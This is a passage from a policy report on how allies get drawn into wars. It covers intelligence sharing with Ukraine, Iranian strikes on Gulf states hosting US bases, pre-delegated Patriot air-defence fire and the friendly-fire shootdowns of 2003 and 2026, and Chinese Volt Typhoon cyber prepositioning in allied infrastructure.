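*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) recounts how the Biden administration published Moscow's plans before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, hoping to deter or at least disrupt the attack. Within three months, American help had become far more specific. According to press reports that Schmitt collected, the United States gave Ukraine the locations of mobile Russian headquarters, which Ukraine combined with intercepted messages to kill several generals. When Ukraine asked about a ship in the Black Sea, American officials identified it as the cruiser *Moskva* and confirmed its position, and Ukraine sank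 it. American warnings also let Ukraine move its air defences before Russian strikes, which then hit empty fields.

The Pentagon's spokesman denied that the United States gave Ukraine the locations of senior commanders or took part in its targeting decisions. Other officials said they had not known that Ukraine would attack the *Moskva*. If so, the attack did not make the United States a co-party under either test. Schmitt concluded that if the other reports were accurate, the states supplying intelligence had arguably become parties to the war, though he stressed that governments had not agreed on any test.

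Washington also limited the intelligence it shared, mainly to avoid helping Ukraine kill Russia's top leaders or strike targets inside Russia. The Moscow Times' *US Curbs Intelligence Sharing With Ukraine to Avoid War With Russia* (2022) quotes Scott Anderson, a former State Department official, who thought giving Ukraine targets would come close to attacking Russia and might lead Russia to respond in kind. Axios' *EU official warns against "inappropriate communication" on intel-sharing with Ukraine* (2022) reports that a European official worried more about publicity and warned that careless talk about the intelligence could "trigger an unexpected reaction" from Moscow.

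The help also made Ukraine dependent on the United States. In March 2025, after President Trump quarrelled with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It resumed about a week later, when Kyiv accepted an American ceasefire proposal. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Intelligence sharing and NATO* called the cut-off a "flashing amber light" for America's other intelligence partners.

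By October a NATO official said the United States was sharing more intelligence than ever, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US shares unprecedented amount of intelligence*. But in November the media reported that Washington had threatened another cut-off unless Kyiv accepted its peace plan. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's allies considering actions in case US stops sharing intelligence with Kyiv* (2025) quotes a NATO official who pointed to commercial alternatives but admitted that some American capabilities were unique. An intelligence cut-off is a form of abandonment, and Washington could carry out its threat much faster than it could withdraw troops.

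### Why Russia did not strike the suppliers

Wentker and colleagues quote Russian officials in 2022 claiming that the United States was planning Ukraine's operations and "directly participating in the hostilities". Russia still did not attack the United States, so legal doubts do not explain its restraint.

Russia most likely held back from attacking Ukraine's suppliers because they were not yet fighting. A missile aimed at an American satellite station or a Polish supply depot could have brought NATO's armies into a war that Russia was already struggling to win, and three NATO members have nuclear weapons. Russia could hurt Ukraine without running that risk. The help also grew gradually, so no single delivery looked worth a wider war. Russia's restraint was not complete, since European governments have blamed it for sabotage and drone flights over their territory, but it stopped short of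 open attack.

The United States later reacted in much the same way when its own enemy was receiving the help. In 2026 Germany's foreign minister said that Russia was evidently giving Iran information about possible targets, according to *Germany Says Russia Is Helping Iran Identify Strike Targets*, from the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The United States did not respond by bombing Russia. Nuclear-armed powers seem able to tolerate one another giving their enemies a good deal of help, although two cases are weak evidence for a general rule.

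### Iran attacks the countries that host American forces

The Gulf states had tried to stay out of the war. A month before it began, Saudi Arabia told Iran that it would not let anyone use its territory or airspace for an attack. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) said much the same, and several governments in the region had urged Washington not to start the war. Iran nonetheless declared that all bases and assets of "hostile forces in the region" were legitimate targets.

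Iran hit Al Udeid in Qatar, where the US coordinates air operations across the Middle East, and the headquarters of the US Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. By early March the UAE alone had counted 165 ballistic missiles and 541 drones. Iran also struck airports, hotels and a port, according to a list the US military published. *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (Opinio Juris, 2026) reports that estimates put the damage to the bases at $800 million within weeks and described some as "almost inoperable".

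Lawyers disagree about how far the Gulf states hosting American bases were involved. Middle East Eye reports Milanovic's view that the Americans had not attacked Iran from Gulf territory, and that Iran had hit bases with no role in the war. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s Use of Force Against Iran* argues that the Americans probably did use such large facilities. It notes that friendly fire brought down three American F-15s over Kuwait while they were supporting the campaign, which suggests that Kuwait had at least opened its airspace. MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* estimates that Gulf bases hosted a third of America's refuelling aircraft at the peak, and that many strike aircraft could not have reached Iran without them.

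The hosts may therefore have helped more than they admitted. But even if they had given Iran good grounds to strike the bases, Iran had no good grounds to attack hotels and civilian airports. Redaelli and Bultrini do not think hosting alone makes a state a co-party. A Gulf state would become one if its officers helped choose targets or plan strikes.

The Gulf states are a clear case of entanglement, because they suffered for their ties to the United States in a war it had started against their advice. Gause (2026), in *American Bases in the Gulf*, reports that some Gulf citizens blame the bases. Iran might have attacked Gulf oil and shipping anyway to put pressure on Washington, but the bases gave it military targets within easy range, unlike those on the American mainland.

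Iran had less to lose than Russia by striking neighboring countries, because the United States was already attacking it, while Russia could still hope to keep NATO out of its war. The bases in the Gulf states were meant to deter Iran, but they protected those states much less once the United States had started the fighting.

### Britain's offer of defensive help

Britain tried to help without joining the war. The United States needs British permission to fly combat missions from British bases. Prime Minister Keir Starmer at first refused, reportedly because the attorney general feared that Britain would be complicit in an unlawful attack. On 1 March, after Iran had begun striking the Gulf, Starmer allowed American aircraft to use bases such as Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean for a "specific and limited defensive purpose". The aircraft could destroy missile sites that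 Iran had used against its neighbours.

The UK government relied on collective self-defence, which lets a state help another that is under armed attack and asks for help. In a legal summary quoted in Rozenberg's *UK will defend its allies*, the government said the decision did not signal "any wider involvement" in the war. British aircraft were also shooting down Iranian drones and missiles aimed at Gulf states. Just Security considers such interceptions lawful.

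The permission for American strikes was much harder to keep within its limits, because the same American headquarters, crews and supply lines served both the defence of the Gulf and the wider campaign against Iran. A missile store might threaten Kuwait one day and Israel the next. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) points out that American pilots were supposed to ignore missiles aimed at their own forces, and that Iran could not tell which bombers were defending its neighbours. It adds that Britain was arguably already a party to the conflict between Iran and the Gulf states, because it was shooting down Iranian weapons.

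Justice in Conflict's *It Is Not Too Late to Change Course* (2026) goes further and argues that heavy bombers flying from Fairford would "unmistakably" make Britain a party to the main war. The American view of Kuwait and Qatar in 2003 supports that conclusion, but the OSCE finding on Belarus counts against it.

It is also unclear whether Britain could check what the Americans did. In parliament on 2 March, Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper was asked whether the government would approve targets, monitor each strike and suspend access after a mistake. She referred to "longstanding operational arrangements", according to Human Rights Watch, which wrote to the attorney general to ask what those arrangements were. A host government that cannot see the target list can give little assurance that its help is only defensive.

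The permission also widened to cover strikes on missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, The Jerusalem Post reports. These strikes are still defensive, but protecting a shipping lane is a less specific aim than stopping launchers that have just fired at an ally, and it has no obvious end.

Iran never accepted the British distinction. By 20 March its foreign minister had told Cooper that letting the Americans use the bases would "definitely be considered as participation in aggression", according to WSWS (2026), a socialist news site hostile to the British government. Later, after a truce had collapsed and Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the Americans had bombed Iran from Fairford and that any base used this way was a legitimate target. Burnham's government kept the arrangement and said Britain was ready to defend itself.

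Iran had few good ways to carry out the threat. A drone slightly damaged the British base at Akrotiri in Cyprus on 2 March, and Britain later said that Akrotiri was not part of the arrangement. Western media reported that two ballistic missiles fired at Diego Garcia missed, and Iran denied firing them. Experts told The Jerusalem Post that Iran might have a missile that could reach London but would probably be inaccurate. Britain had let the Americans launch strikes and suffered slight damage, while Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at the UAE, which had publicly refused to help. Distance and Iran's limited weapons explain this difference much better than the law does.

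### What the two wars imply for Japan and Australia

If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States and its allies sent the island only intelligence, they would be in roughly the same position as Ukraine's suppliers. Beijing would probably complain and punish them economically, but it would have a strong reason not to attack them, since that could bring them into the war. That reason would weaken once American forces were fighting China, and Japan's position would then be closer to Qatar's. The danger to Japan therefore depends less on how much data it shares than on whether the United States decides to fight.

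The comparison with the Gulf may somewhat overstate the danger. Iran's government was fighting for its survival when it struck its neighbours, and several of them were too weak to do it much harm in return. China would be choosing when to start a war, and Japan's forces are strong enough to give it a reason to spare the bases at first. However, China has many more missiles than Iran, and they are more accurate.

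Japan might follow Britain in letting the United States use its bases only to protect shipping or shoot down missiles. That limit could matter to Japanese voters and courts, but it would probably not reassure China, which could not tell which American sorties kept to the limit and would have seen how quickly Britain expanded its permission.

Washington must consult Tokyo before combat flights, but not about the data Japanese radars send to American ships, so that data would get even less scrutiny. Japanese governments have long treated sharing general intelligence as permissible, but have seen a danger in telling an ally to fire at a particular target, because that could make Japan part of the ally's use of force. Schmitt and Wentker draw a similar line, and a pooled targeting system would blur both. Kudrin lists Japan and South Korea among the host countries whose forces already share data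 with the Americans in real time.

Australia is further from the likely fighting and in that respect more like Britain. Its most important contribution may be Pine Gap, a base near Alice Springs where Australians and Americans together collect signals and missile warnings from satellites. Australian governments say that everything there happens with their "full knowledge and concurrence". This reassures Australians that their country is still in charge, but the government would find it awkward to plead ignorance if data from Pine Gap guided a strike on a Chinese ship. China would have military reasons to attack the base whatever Australia's legal status. If the Diego Garcia reports are right, even a country weaker than China may try to hit a distant base.

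Both governments could ask for a record of which strikes used their data, and for the ability to cut off one use without leaving the whole system. This would give them some of the control that Britain had over its Caribbean intelligence. But the United States would then have to plan for losing an ally's data during a battle, and it would surely want the same right in return. Ukraine experienced such a cutoff in March 2025, when the United States paused intelligence sharing.

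## Automated and pre-delegated fire in allied air and missile defence

The crew of an air-defence battery may have less than a minute to decide whether to fire, whereas an ally asked for targeting data can usually take hours or days to answer. Governments therefore have to grant authority to fire in advance, which is called pre-delegation. They write rules that tell lower commanders when to shoot, and in some systems they let a computer fire unless somebody stops it. In an alliance, this means that one member's crew or software can fire a shot that the other governments never discussed.

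### From detection to launch

A battery works through five steps. Radars or satellites detect an object, and computers track it to calculate its speed and course. The crew or a computer then identifies it as friendly, hostile or neither. The battery assigns a launcher and loads the target's position into the interceptor, then fires.

Patriot, an American system that many allies also use, takes roughly 20 seconds to detect a launch, 10 to 60 to verify it and identify the target, and another 20 to choose a launcher and upload the data, according to course slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The interceptor therefore leaves the ground about 50 to 100 seconds after detection begins.

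Suppose China fires a ballistic missile from its coast at an American base on Okinawa, about 800 km away. Ignoring air resistance, the time the engine burns and the curve of the Earth, a missile on the most efficient path over a distance R flies for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For 800 km, that is about 404 seconds, or just under seven minutes. The missile arrives at about 2.8 km per second. If the defending battery's own radar first picks it up 150 km away, the crew has about 54 seconds before impact.

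| | Battery relies on its own radar | Satellite or distant radar warns it 60 seconds after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Time until impact | 54 seconds | 344 seconds |
| Time needed before firing | 50 to 100 seconds | 50 to 100 seconds |
| Time left | 4 seconds at best | 244 to 294 seconds |

Newer equipment is probably faster than the 2004 figures, but a battery on its own would still have very little time, and the interceptor needs some of it to reach the target. The crew can save the most time on verification, which is also the step where a person might notice a mistake. An automatic mode saves that time because the computer doesn't wait for a person. Early warning from an ally's sensors also gives the crew more time, so allies that share data may need automatic fire less than allies that don't.

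Hypersonic glide vehicles make the problem worse, though they are not always faster than ballistic missiles. They fly lower, which hides them from ground radars for longer, and they can turn. A crew might know one is coming but not know until late in its flight which country it will hit, or which ally's launcher should intercept it.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a CNAS paper, describes Patriot's two operating modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. The Army adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would have been few friendly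 aircraft to hit. Patriot works much lower, in busier airspace.

### Who may order the shot

Engagement authority is the right to order a battery to fire. When a radar and a launcher belong to different states, the launcher's owner normally keeps this authority, and the radar's owner controls only whether to send the data. A government can also put its launchers under a coalition commander, usually with limits on their use. Crews almost always keep the right to defend themselves without asking permission.

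Commanders usually control when crews may fire by choosing one of three settings. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.

Authority can be complicated even when one state dominates a coalition. In the 2003 Iraq war, an American-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, but the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the US Army's batteries. British officers served in the coalition headquarters, and four other countries supplied more than a third of the Patriot units.

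### The 2003 Patriot shootdowns

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded and the ninth probably did. But Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it began to descend, an American battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The crew queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system in which friendly aircraft answer a signal with a code. They got no reply and fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

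*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, says the battery crew followed its rules. The inquiry faulted those rules and much else. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had failed, probably because of a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler IFF query that all coalition aircraft used, so the battery could send only the encrypted one.

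The inquiry also blamed the battery's "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew had no direct links to its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The inquiry thought a better view of the surrounding airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system.

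After the Tornado's loss, commanders tried to add a human check. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing a battalion's fire told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries would then fire automatically. One battery fired an interceptor. There was no missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

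Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. But by Hawley's count, two of the system's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. Because friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, a system can identify nearly every aircraft it tracks correctly and still be wrong in a large share of its engagements. The crew needs to know the error rate among shots, which they could not learn from being told to "trust the system".

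The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. It found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very badly, as they had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. Patriot, radar aircraft and Aegis warships did not share or match their tracks nearly as well as planners had assumed. The board thought largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the conditions in Iraq, and wanted operators to have more control.

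Hawley agrees about the causes but doubts that an operator who only supervises the computer is much of a safeguard. People are bad at watching a system that is usually right and then taking over within seconds. A general asked him how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks a poorly trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice, even if the rules require human control. He warned the Army about this in 1992, and wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and operational tests still produced similar mistakes.

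### The Kuwaiti shootdown of March 2026

Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the Iran war. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. The phrase "air defences" suggested ground-based missiles, and some commentators thought of Patriot. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* mentions the 2003 cases in its discussion of the incident.

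Later reporting points to a human pilot. The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by the defence news site TWZ, cited three people familiar with initial reports who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, also cites people who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind.

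If that is right, the identification step failed, but not because of automation. The former pilot said that a pilot on an air-defence mission should first query the other aircraft by IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, go and look at it. Even an aircraft with its transponder switched off is not a legitimate target unless it shows hostile intent. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) notes that both types of aircraft carry IFF, so it is still unclear why the Kuwaiti pilot would have fired.

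Kuwait's defenders were under great strain. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (Brook, Bynum and colleagues, 2026) describes an Army report which found that no radar or other defence had detected the drone and no alarm had sounded. A force that has just failed to detect a real attack may be quicker to fire at the next thing it sees. That could help explain the shootdown, though nobody has shown that it influenced the Kuwaiti pilot.

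On Iranian state television in June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed to have bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two F-5 fighters, flying below 50 feet. They also claimed to have confused the Kuwaitis into shooting down the F-15Es. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports this account without endorsing it, and describes the claim that one Kuwaiti jet shot down all three F-15Es as uncorroborated. The men had strong reason to boast, but their story fits CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft.

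Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that by late September the official inquiry had still not fully explained the mistake. Specialists who studied images of the incident thought a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets, Valduga adds. An October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) cites only CENTCOM's original statement on the three losses, so the investigators had probably published nothing by then.

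The United States had built a regional network of air defences with its partners before the war, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), but this did not prevent the shootdown. Such mistakes also happen within one country's forces. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. On 4 December 2026 an American pilot ejected from an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz because of what CENTCOM called "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that this incident also followed Iranian drone and missile attacks, and that a full investigation is under way.

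Kuwait's friendly fire did not damage the coalition much, at least in public. CENTCOM thanked Kuwait for its help in the same statement that announced the losses. Allies can forgive friendly fire fairly easily, since they don't want to quarrel during a war. A mistaken shot at a Chinese aircraft would be much harder to settle.

### Shared defences in Asia and NATO

The United States and Japan have the most closely connected missile defences in Asia. Officers from both countries work in a coordination centre at Yokota air base near Tokyo, two American radars in Japan scan for launches, and the two navies' Aegis ships can exchange target tracks by data link. The allies jointly developed the SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that hits ballistic missiles in space. In 2024 they agreed to develop another, the Glide Phase Interceptor, for use against hypersonic gliders in the 2030s. Although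 the allies share interceptor designs, each navy still decides when to fire its own missiles.

Japan has a formal system of pre-delegation. With the prime minister's approval, its defence minister can order the armed forces in advance to destroy ballistic missiles that threaten to fall on Japan. Japanese governments have kept such orders in force for long periods since 2016 because of North Korean tests. A crew acting on such an order does not need the cabinet to declare a survival-threatening situation.

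An interception on behalf of the United States would be different. In August 2017 North Korea threatened to fire four missiles over Japan towards Guam, and estimated their flight time at about 18 minutes. Itsunori Onodera, then Japan's defence minister, said that Japan could legally shoot them down if the attack amounted to a survival-threatening situation. The cabinet would be unlikely to make that finding in 18 minutes, let alone obtain parliament's approval, so in practice it would have to decide before the launch or let the missiles pass.

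South Korea shares less. Since December 2023 it has exchanged real-time warning data on North Korean missiles with Japan and the United States. This helps because South Korean radars are better placed to observe a launch, while Japanese radars are better placed to track the end of a flight over the sea. The arrangement gives no country a say over another's interceptors and does not cover Chinese missiles. If the three governments extended it to China, South Korean radars could help defend American bases on Okinawa in a Taiwan war. That would involve South Korea more deeply than its leaders have been willing to discuss.

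NATO has a common air command that can direct fighters from several countries. The United States also runs missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland that help protect the other allies. NATO's 32 governments could not meet and agree while a missile was in flight, so they had to approve the rules for firing in advance.

There is little public evidence that any of these allies uses modern AI to decide when to launch an interceptor. Patriot's automatic mode follows fixed, decades-old rules. The best documented AI aid is Maven, whose known uses are in planning strikes. In a 2024 policy, Japan's defence ministry listed target identification and command among the uses for AI.

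AI could help air defence most with identification. A system trained on thousands of ordinary flights might have recognised a Tornado returning home, when fixed criteria could identify it only as a fast, descending object. But the system would have had far fewer examples of real attacks to learn from. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle" because it cannot reliably handle ambiguous situations, and a learned system could fail in the same way in the first hours of a war unlike any in its training data.

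### How one member's shot could involve the others

The risk of escalation depends on what the interceptor hits. Destroying a missile in flight kills nobody, and its owner can say little about it, whereas shooting down an aircraft usually causes casualties and a public dispute. Since defenders mainly need automation against missiles, the shots they are most likely to automate are also the least likely to start a war. This is only a partial safeguard, because a shot meant for a missile can still hit an aircraft. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, killing its pilot, was firing at a missile that did not exist.

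In August 2022 China fired ballistic missiles around Taiwan during an exercise, and Japan said five of them landed in its exclusive economic zone. If China did something similar in a much tenser crisis, trackers might not be able to tell for the first minute or so whether a missile was headed for the sea near Yonaguni or for Yonaguni itself. If a Japanese destroyer shot the missile down using data from an American radar, Beijing would protest, but it could treat the incident as the loss of a test missile.

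Now suppose that the destroyer, expecting an attack, misidentifies a Chinese fighter and shoots it down. Chinese pilots nearby fire back at the ship. An American destroyer a few miles away also comes under fire, or its crew thinks it has, and shoots in self-defence. Each crew has followed its own rules, and American and Chinese forces are fighting before anyone in Washington has considered whether the US–Japan treaty applies. Article V would not clearly cover an attack on a ship at sea. If the fighting spread, it would be a case of entanglement but not of entrapment.

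Governments have usually stopped well short of that. In November 2015 Turkey, a NATO member, shot down a Russian bomber that it said had been in its airspace for 17 seconds. Three years earlier, after Syria shot down a Turkish jet, Turkey had changed its rules to let its forces fire more readily at aircraft approaching from Syria. The other allies expressed support for Turkey and urged calm, and Russia retaliated with trade sanctions on Turkey alone. In September 2025 Polish and Dutch fighters shot down Russian drones over Poland. Poland asked its allies for consultations, and neither side escalated.

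A far deadlier mistake happened in 1988, when the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner during a skirmish with Iranian boats, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was diving towards them. Iran did not start a wider war, and later that month it accepted a ceasefire with Iraq.

These cases suggest that a single shot, even a terrible one, does not commit an alliance to war if the governments involved want to avoid it. They are less reassuring about Taiwan, because none of them involved two sides that each expected the other to start a major war within hours. If Chinese commanders already feared an American attack, they might take a shootdown as the start of it, and they would have strong military reasons not to wait for an explanation.

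A shared picture of the airspace could prevent the first mistake. The best evidence is the Tornado's loss, since the British inquiry thought that a wider view would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. In a crisis near Taiwan, a Japanese radar might show an American crew that its target was an airliner, or that a missile would fall harmlessly into the sea.

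Sharing radar tracks helps much less if every screen shows the same error. Suppose each of two radars produces a false missile track once in a hundred alarms. If their errors are independent and commanders require both radars to agree, a false track will get through only once in 10,000. But if the second crew only sees the first radar's track on its own display, the rate is still one in a hundred, and the second crew's agreement makes everyone more confident. Allied systems therefore need to show which sensors detected an object.

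### What safeguards cost in time

A national veto over each shot is impractical against ballistic missiles. Fifty-four seconds is too short to consult a minister, and even the longer case above leaves less than five minutes after the slowest engagement steps. A government can more usefully apply its veto to the rules, by deciding in advance where and against which targets its launchers or data may be used. Its partners then have to plan for gaps wherever it refuses, and an opponent who learns of the gaps will aim for them.

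Weapons-hold zones and safe corridors have smaller drawbacks. The Defense Science Board recommended corridors for returning aircraft, and the British inquiry found that planners might have routed the Tornado differently if they had taken the batteries' positions into account. But the enemy may discover a corridor and send a missile down it. A weapons-hold order would probably not have saved the Tornado either, because such orders normally allow self-defence, and the crew thought it was defending itself. The definition of self-defence may therefore matter more than the zone. A rule that a single unconfirmed radar track is not enough to justify firing in self-defence would have applied to both 2003 shootdowns.

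Human confirmation is the safeguard whose drawback is easiest to measure. After Patriot's second mistake in 2003, the US Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Hawley thinks this effectively took Patriot out of the war, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for controllers to approve a shot. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody was harmed by the decision. China could launch far more missiles than Iraq did, and Hawley, though he criticises the automatic mode, accepts that people approving each shot could not cope with an attack on that scale.

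The sensible compromise is to let batteries fire automatically at ballistic missiles that two independent sensors have confirmed, and to require a person to approve any shot at anything that might have people aboard. This adds little delay while the data links work. But a war with China would probably begin with attacks on those links, and a battery that has lost them is the most likely to make a mistake and the least able to get help. Before a war, a battery that has been cut off should probably hold its fire unless missiles have already begun to land, because one wrong shot could start the fighting. Once the war has begun, holding fire could mean losing the base the battery is guarding.

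An ally that hosts a missile defence battery has an interest in when the battery is switched to automatic mode. The US Army keeps Patriot launchers on Okinawa. The 1960 US-Japan notes on prior consultation probably do not oblige Washington to tell Tokyo before switching those launchers to automatic mode, because firing to protect a base in Japan counts as defending Japan. Tokyo could still ask for notice of the switch without asking for a veto. The notice would apply to the change of mode and not to each shot, so it would not add to the time a crew needs to fire.

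## Volt Typhoon and cyber access to allied infrastructure

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese state, has broken into American power, water, transport and communications companies. American officials believe the group wants to be able to shut these services down in a war. Gaining access in advance for this purpose is called cyber prepositioning. Allies have reason to worry too, because American forces in Asia depend on civilian ports and power stations, many of them in other countries. After a cyberattack on a port or a power grid, governments can take weeks to say who was responsible, and the intruder may have been inside the network for years.

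### From Guam to the warning of February 2024

Microsoft and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, exposed Volt Typhoon in May 2023. The group's victims included organisations on Guam, which American forces would need in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft concluded, with only medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis (Bamber and Shelley, *Major Cyber Incident*, 2026).

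By February 2024 American agencies were more certain. They had investigated several of the break-ins and found signs that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some networks for at least five years. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint warning from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, and the other Five Eyes countries, the American agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to cause disruption. The American transport security agency, TSA (2024), quoted CISA's director as calling the discoveries so far "likely the tip of the iceberg".

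The other governments said much less about their own countries. Australia and New Zealand warned that their infrastructure could be vulnerable to similar activity. Canada thought the direct threat to its infrastructure was lower than the threat to America's, but expected an American outage to affect Canada too because the two countries' systems are connected.

### Why officials expect disruption

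Nobody has publicly traced a blackout to Volt Typhoon, so officials have had to infer its purpose from its behaviour. Water companies hold few secrets worth stealing, and some of the other victims were small organisations that mattered mainly because they served larger ones or important places. Once inside, the group mostly studied the network. Private-sector investigators did not see it take any data except the credentials it needed to get back in, yet it returned to the same organisations for years to check that it still had access. It also looked for routes from office computers to the equipment that runs power and water systems, and in one confirmed case it reached a control system.

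This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because spies also keep access they are not using. Mike Burgess, the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic security service, said in the speech *National security is your business* (2025) that the group had also stolen sensitive information, but he agreed that its aim was disruption.

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, behaved much more like a conventional spy. It broke into American telephone companies and obtained senior officials' calls and text messages. According to SecurityWeek's *China Admitted to Volt Typhoon Cyberattacks on US Critical Infrastructure*, the US government considers Volt Typhoon's break-ins an unacceptable provocation, whereas Salt Typhoon's resemble what American spies do to other countries.

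The difference would be harder to see in a crisis. Someone who can listen in on a telephone network may also be able to shut it down, and Burgess warned that what an intruder does next is "a matter of intent not capability". A government that discovered Chinese hackers in its telephone network during a blockade of Taiwan would probably assume they meant to shut it down.

### What Chinese officials reportedly said in Geneva

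China denies that Volt Typhoon is connected to the Chinese state. In April 2024 its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published *Volt Typhoon* (2024), which linked the group to ransomware criminals and accused American agencies of inventing the Chinese connection to get more money from Congress. Wang Lei, the foreign ministry's coordinator for cyber affairs, promoted the report in a state television interview, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) published.

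Eight months later, at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, Wang reportedly gave American officials a different account. He indicated that the break-ins resulted from American military support for Taiwan, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Paganini's *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* (2025). The Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* lists ports, water utilities and airports among the targets. SecurityWeek describes the Chinese remarks as "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but the Americans took them as an admission and concluded that Beijing wanted to scare the United States out of a war over Taiwan.

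China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the article "complete disinformation" in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on U.S. Media’s Distorted and False Report* (2025). It added that China had complained to Washington about American cyberattacks on Chinese infrastructure and about military cyber cooperation between the United States and Taiwan.

No transcript of the meeting is public, and the story depends on what unnamed Americans thought Wang meant. The denial isn't much evidence either, because Beijing would have issued it whether or not the story was true. If the Americans understood Wang correctly, Beijing was trying to use its hidden access as a threat. That is awkward because a threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and once American companies know about intruders, they can look for them and remove them.

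In early 2024, American authorities broke up a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon was using, but the group switched to another. In October 2026, researchers at the American company Lumen Technologies said they had notified hundreds of victims of the newer operation, including defence contractors and organisations in energy, water, shipping and rail (Kapko, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, 2026). They did not think they had found every victim. DiMolfetta cites sources who say the hackers also affected Energy Department facilities (*China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026).

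In August 2026 American agencies warned about another China-linked hacking group, QTFY, which has targeted defence companies, telecommunications and local government since 2018, according to gHale's *China-Linked Hacking Group Targets Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Those targets could be as useful for espionage as for sabotage.

### Evidence from Australia, Taiwan, Japan and Singapore

Governments outside the United States have published less, and they do not always name the country they suspect.

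| Place | What officials have reported | Have they named China? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, including Guam | Long-term access to infrastructure, in preparation for disruption | Yes |
| Australia | Probing of infrastructure, and one company compromised for possible sabotage | Yes for the probing |
| Taiwan | Millions of attempted break-ins a day, some aimed at backup communications | Yes |
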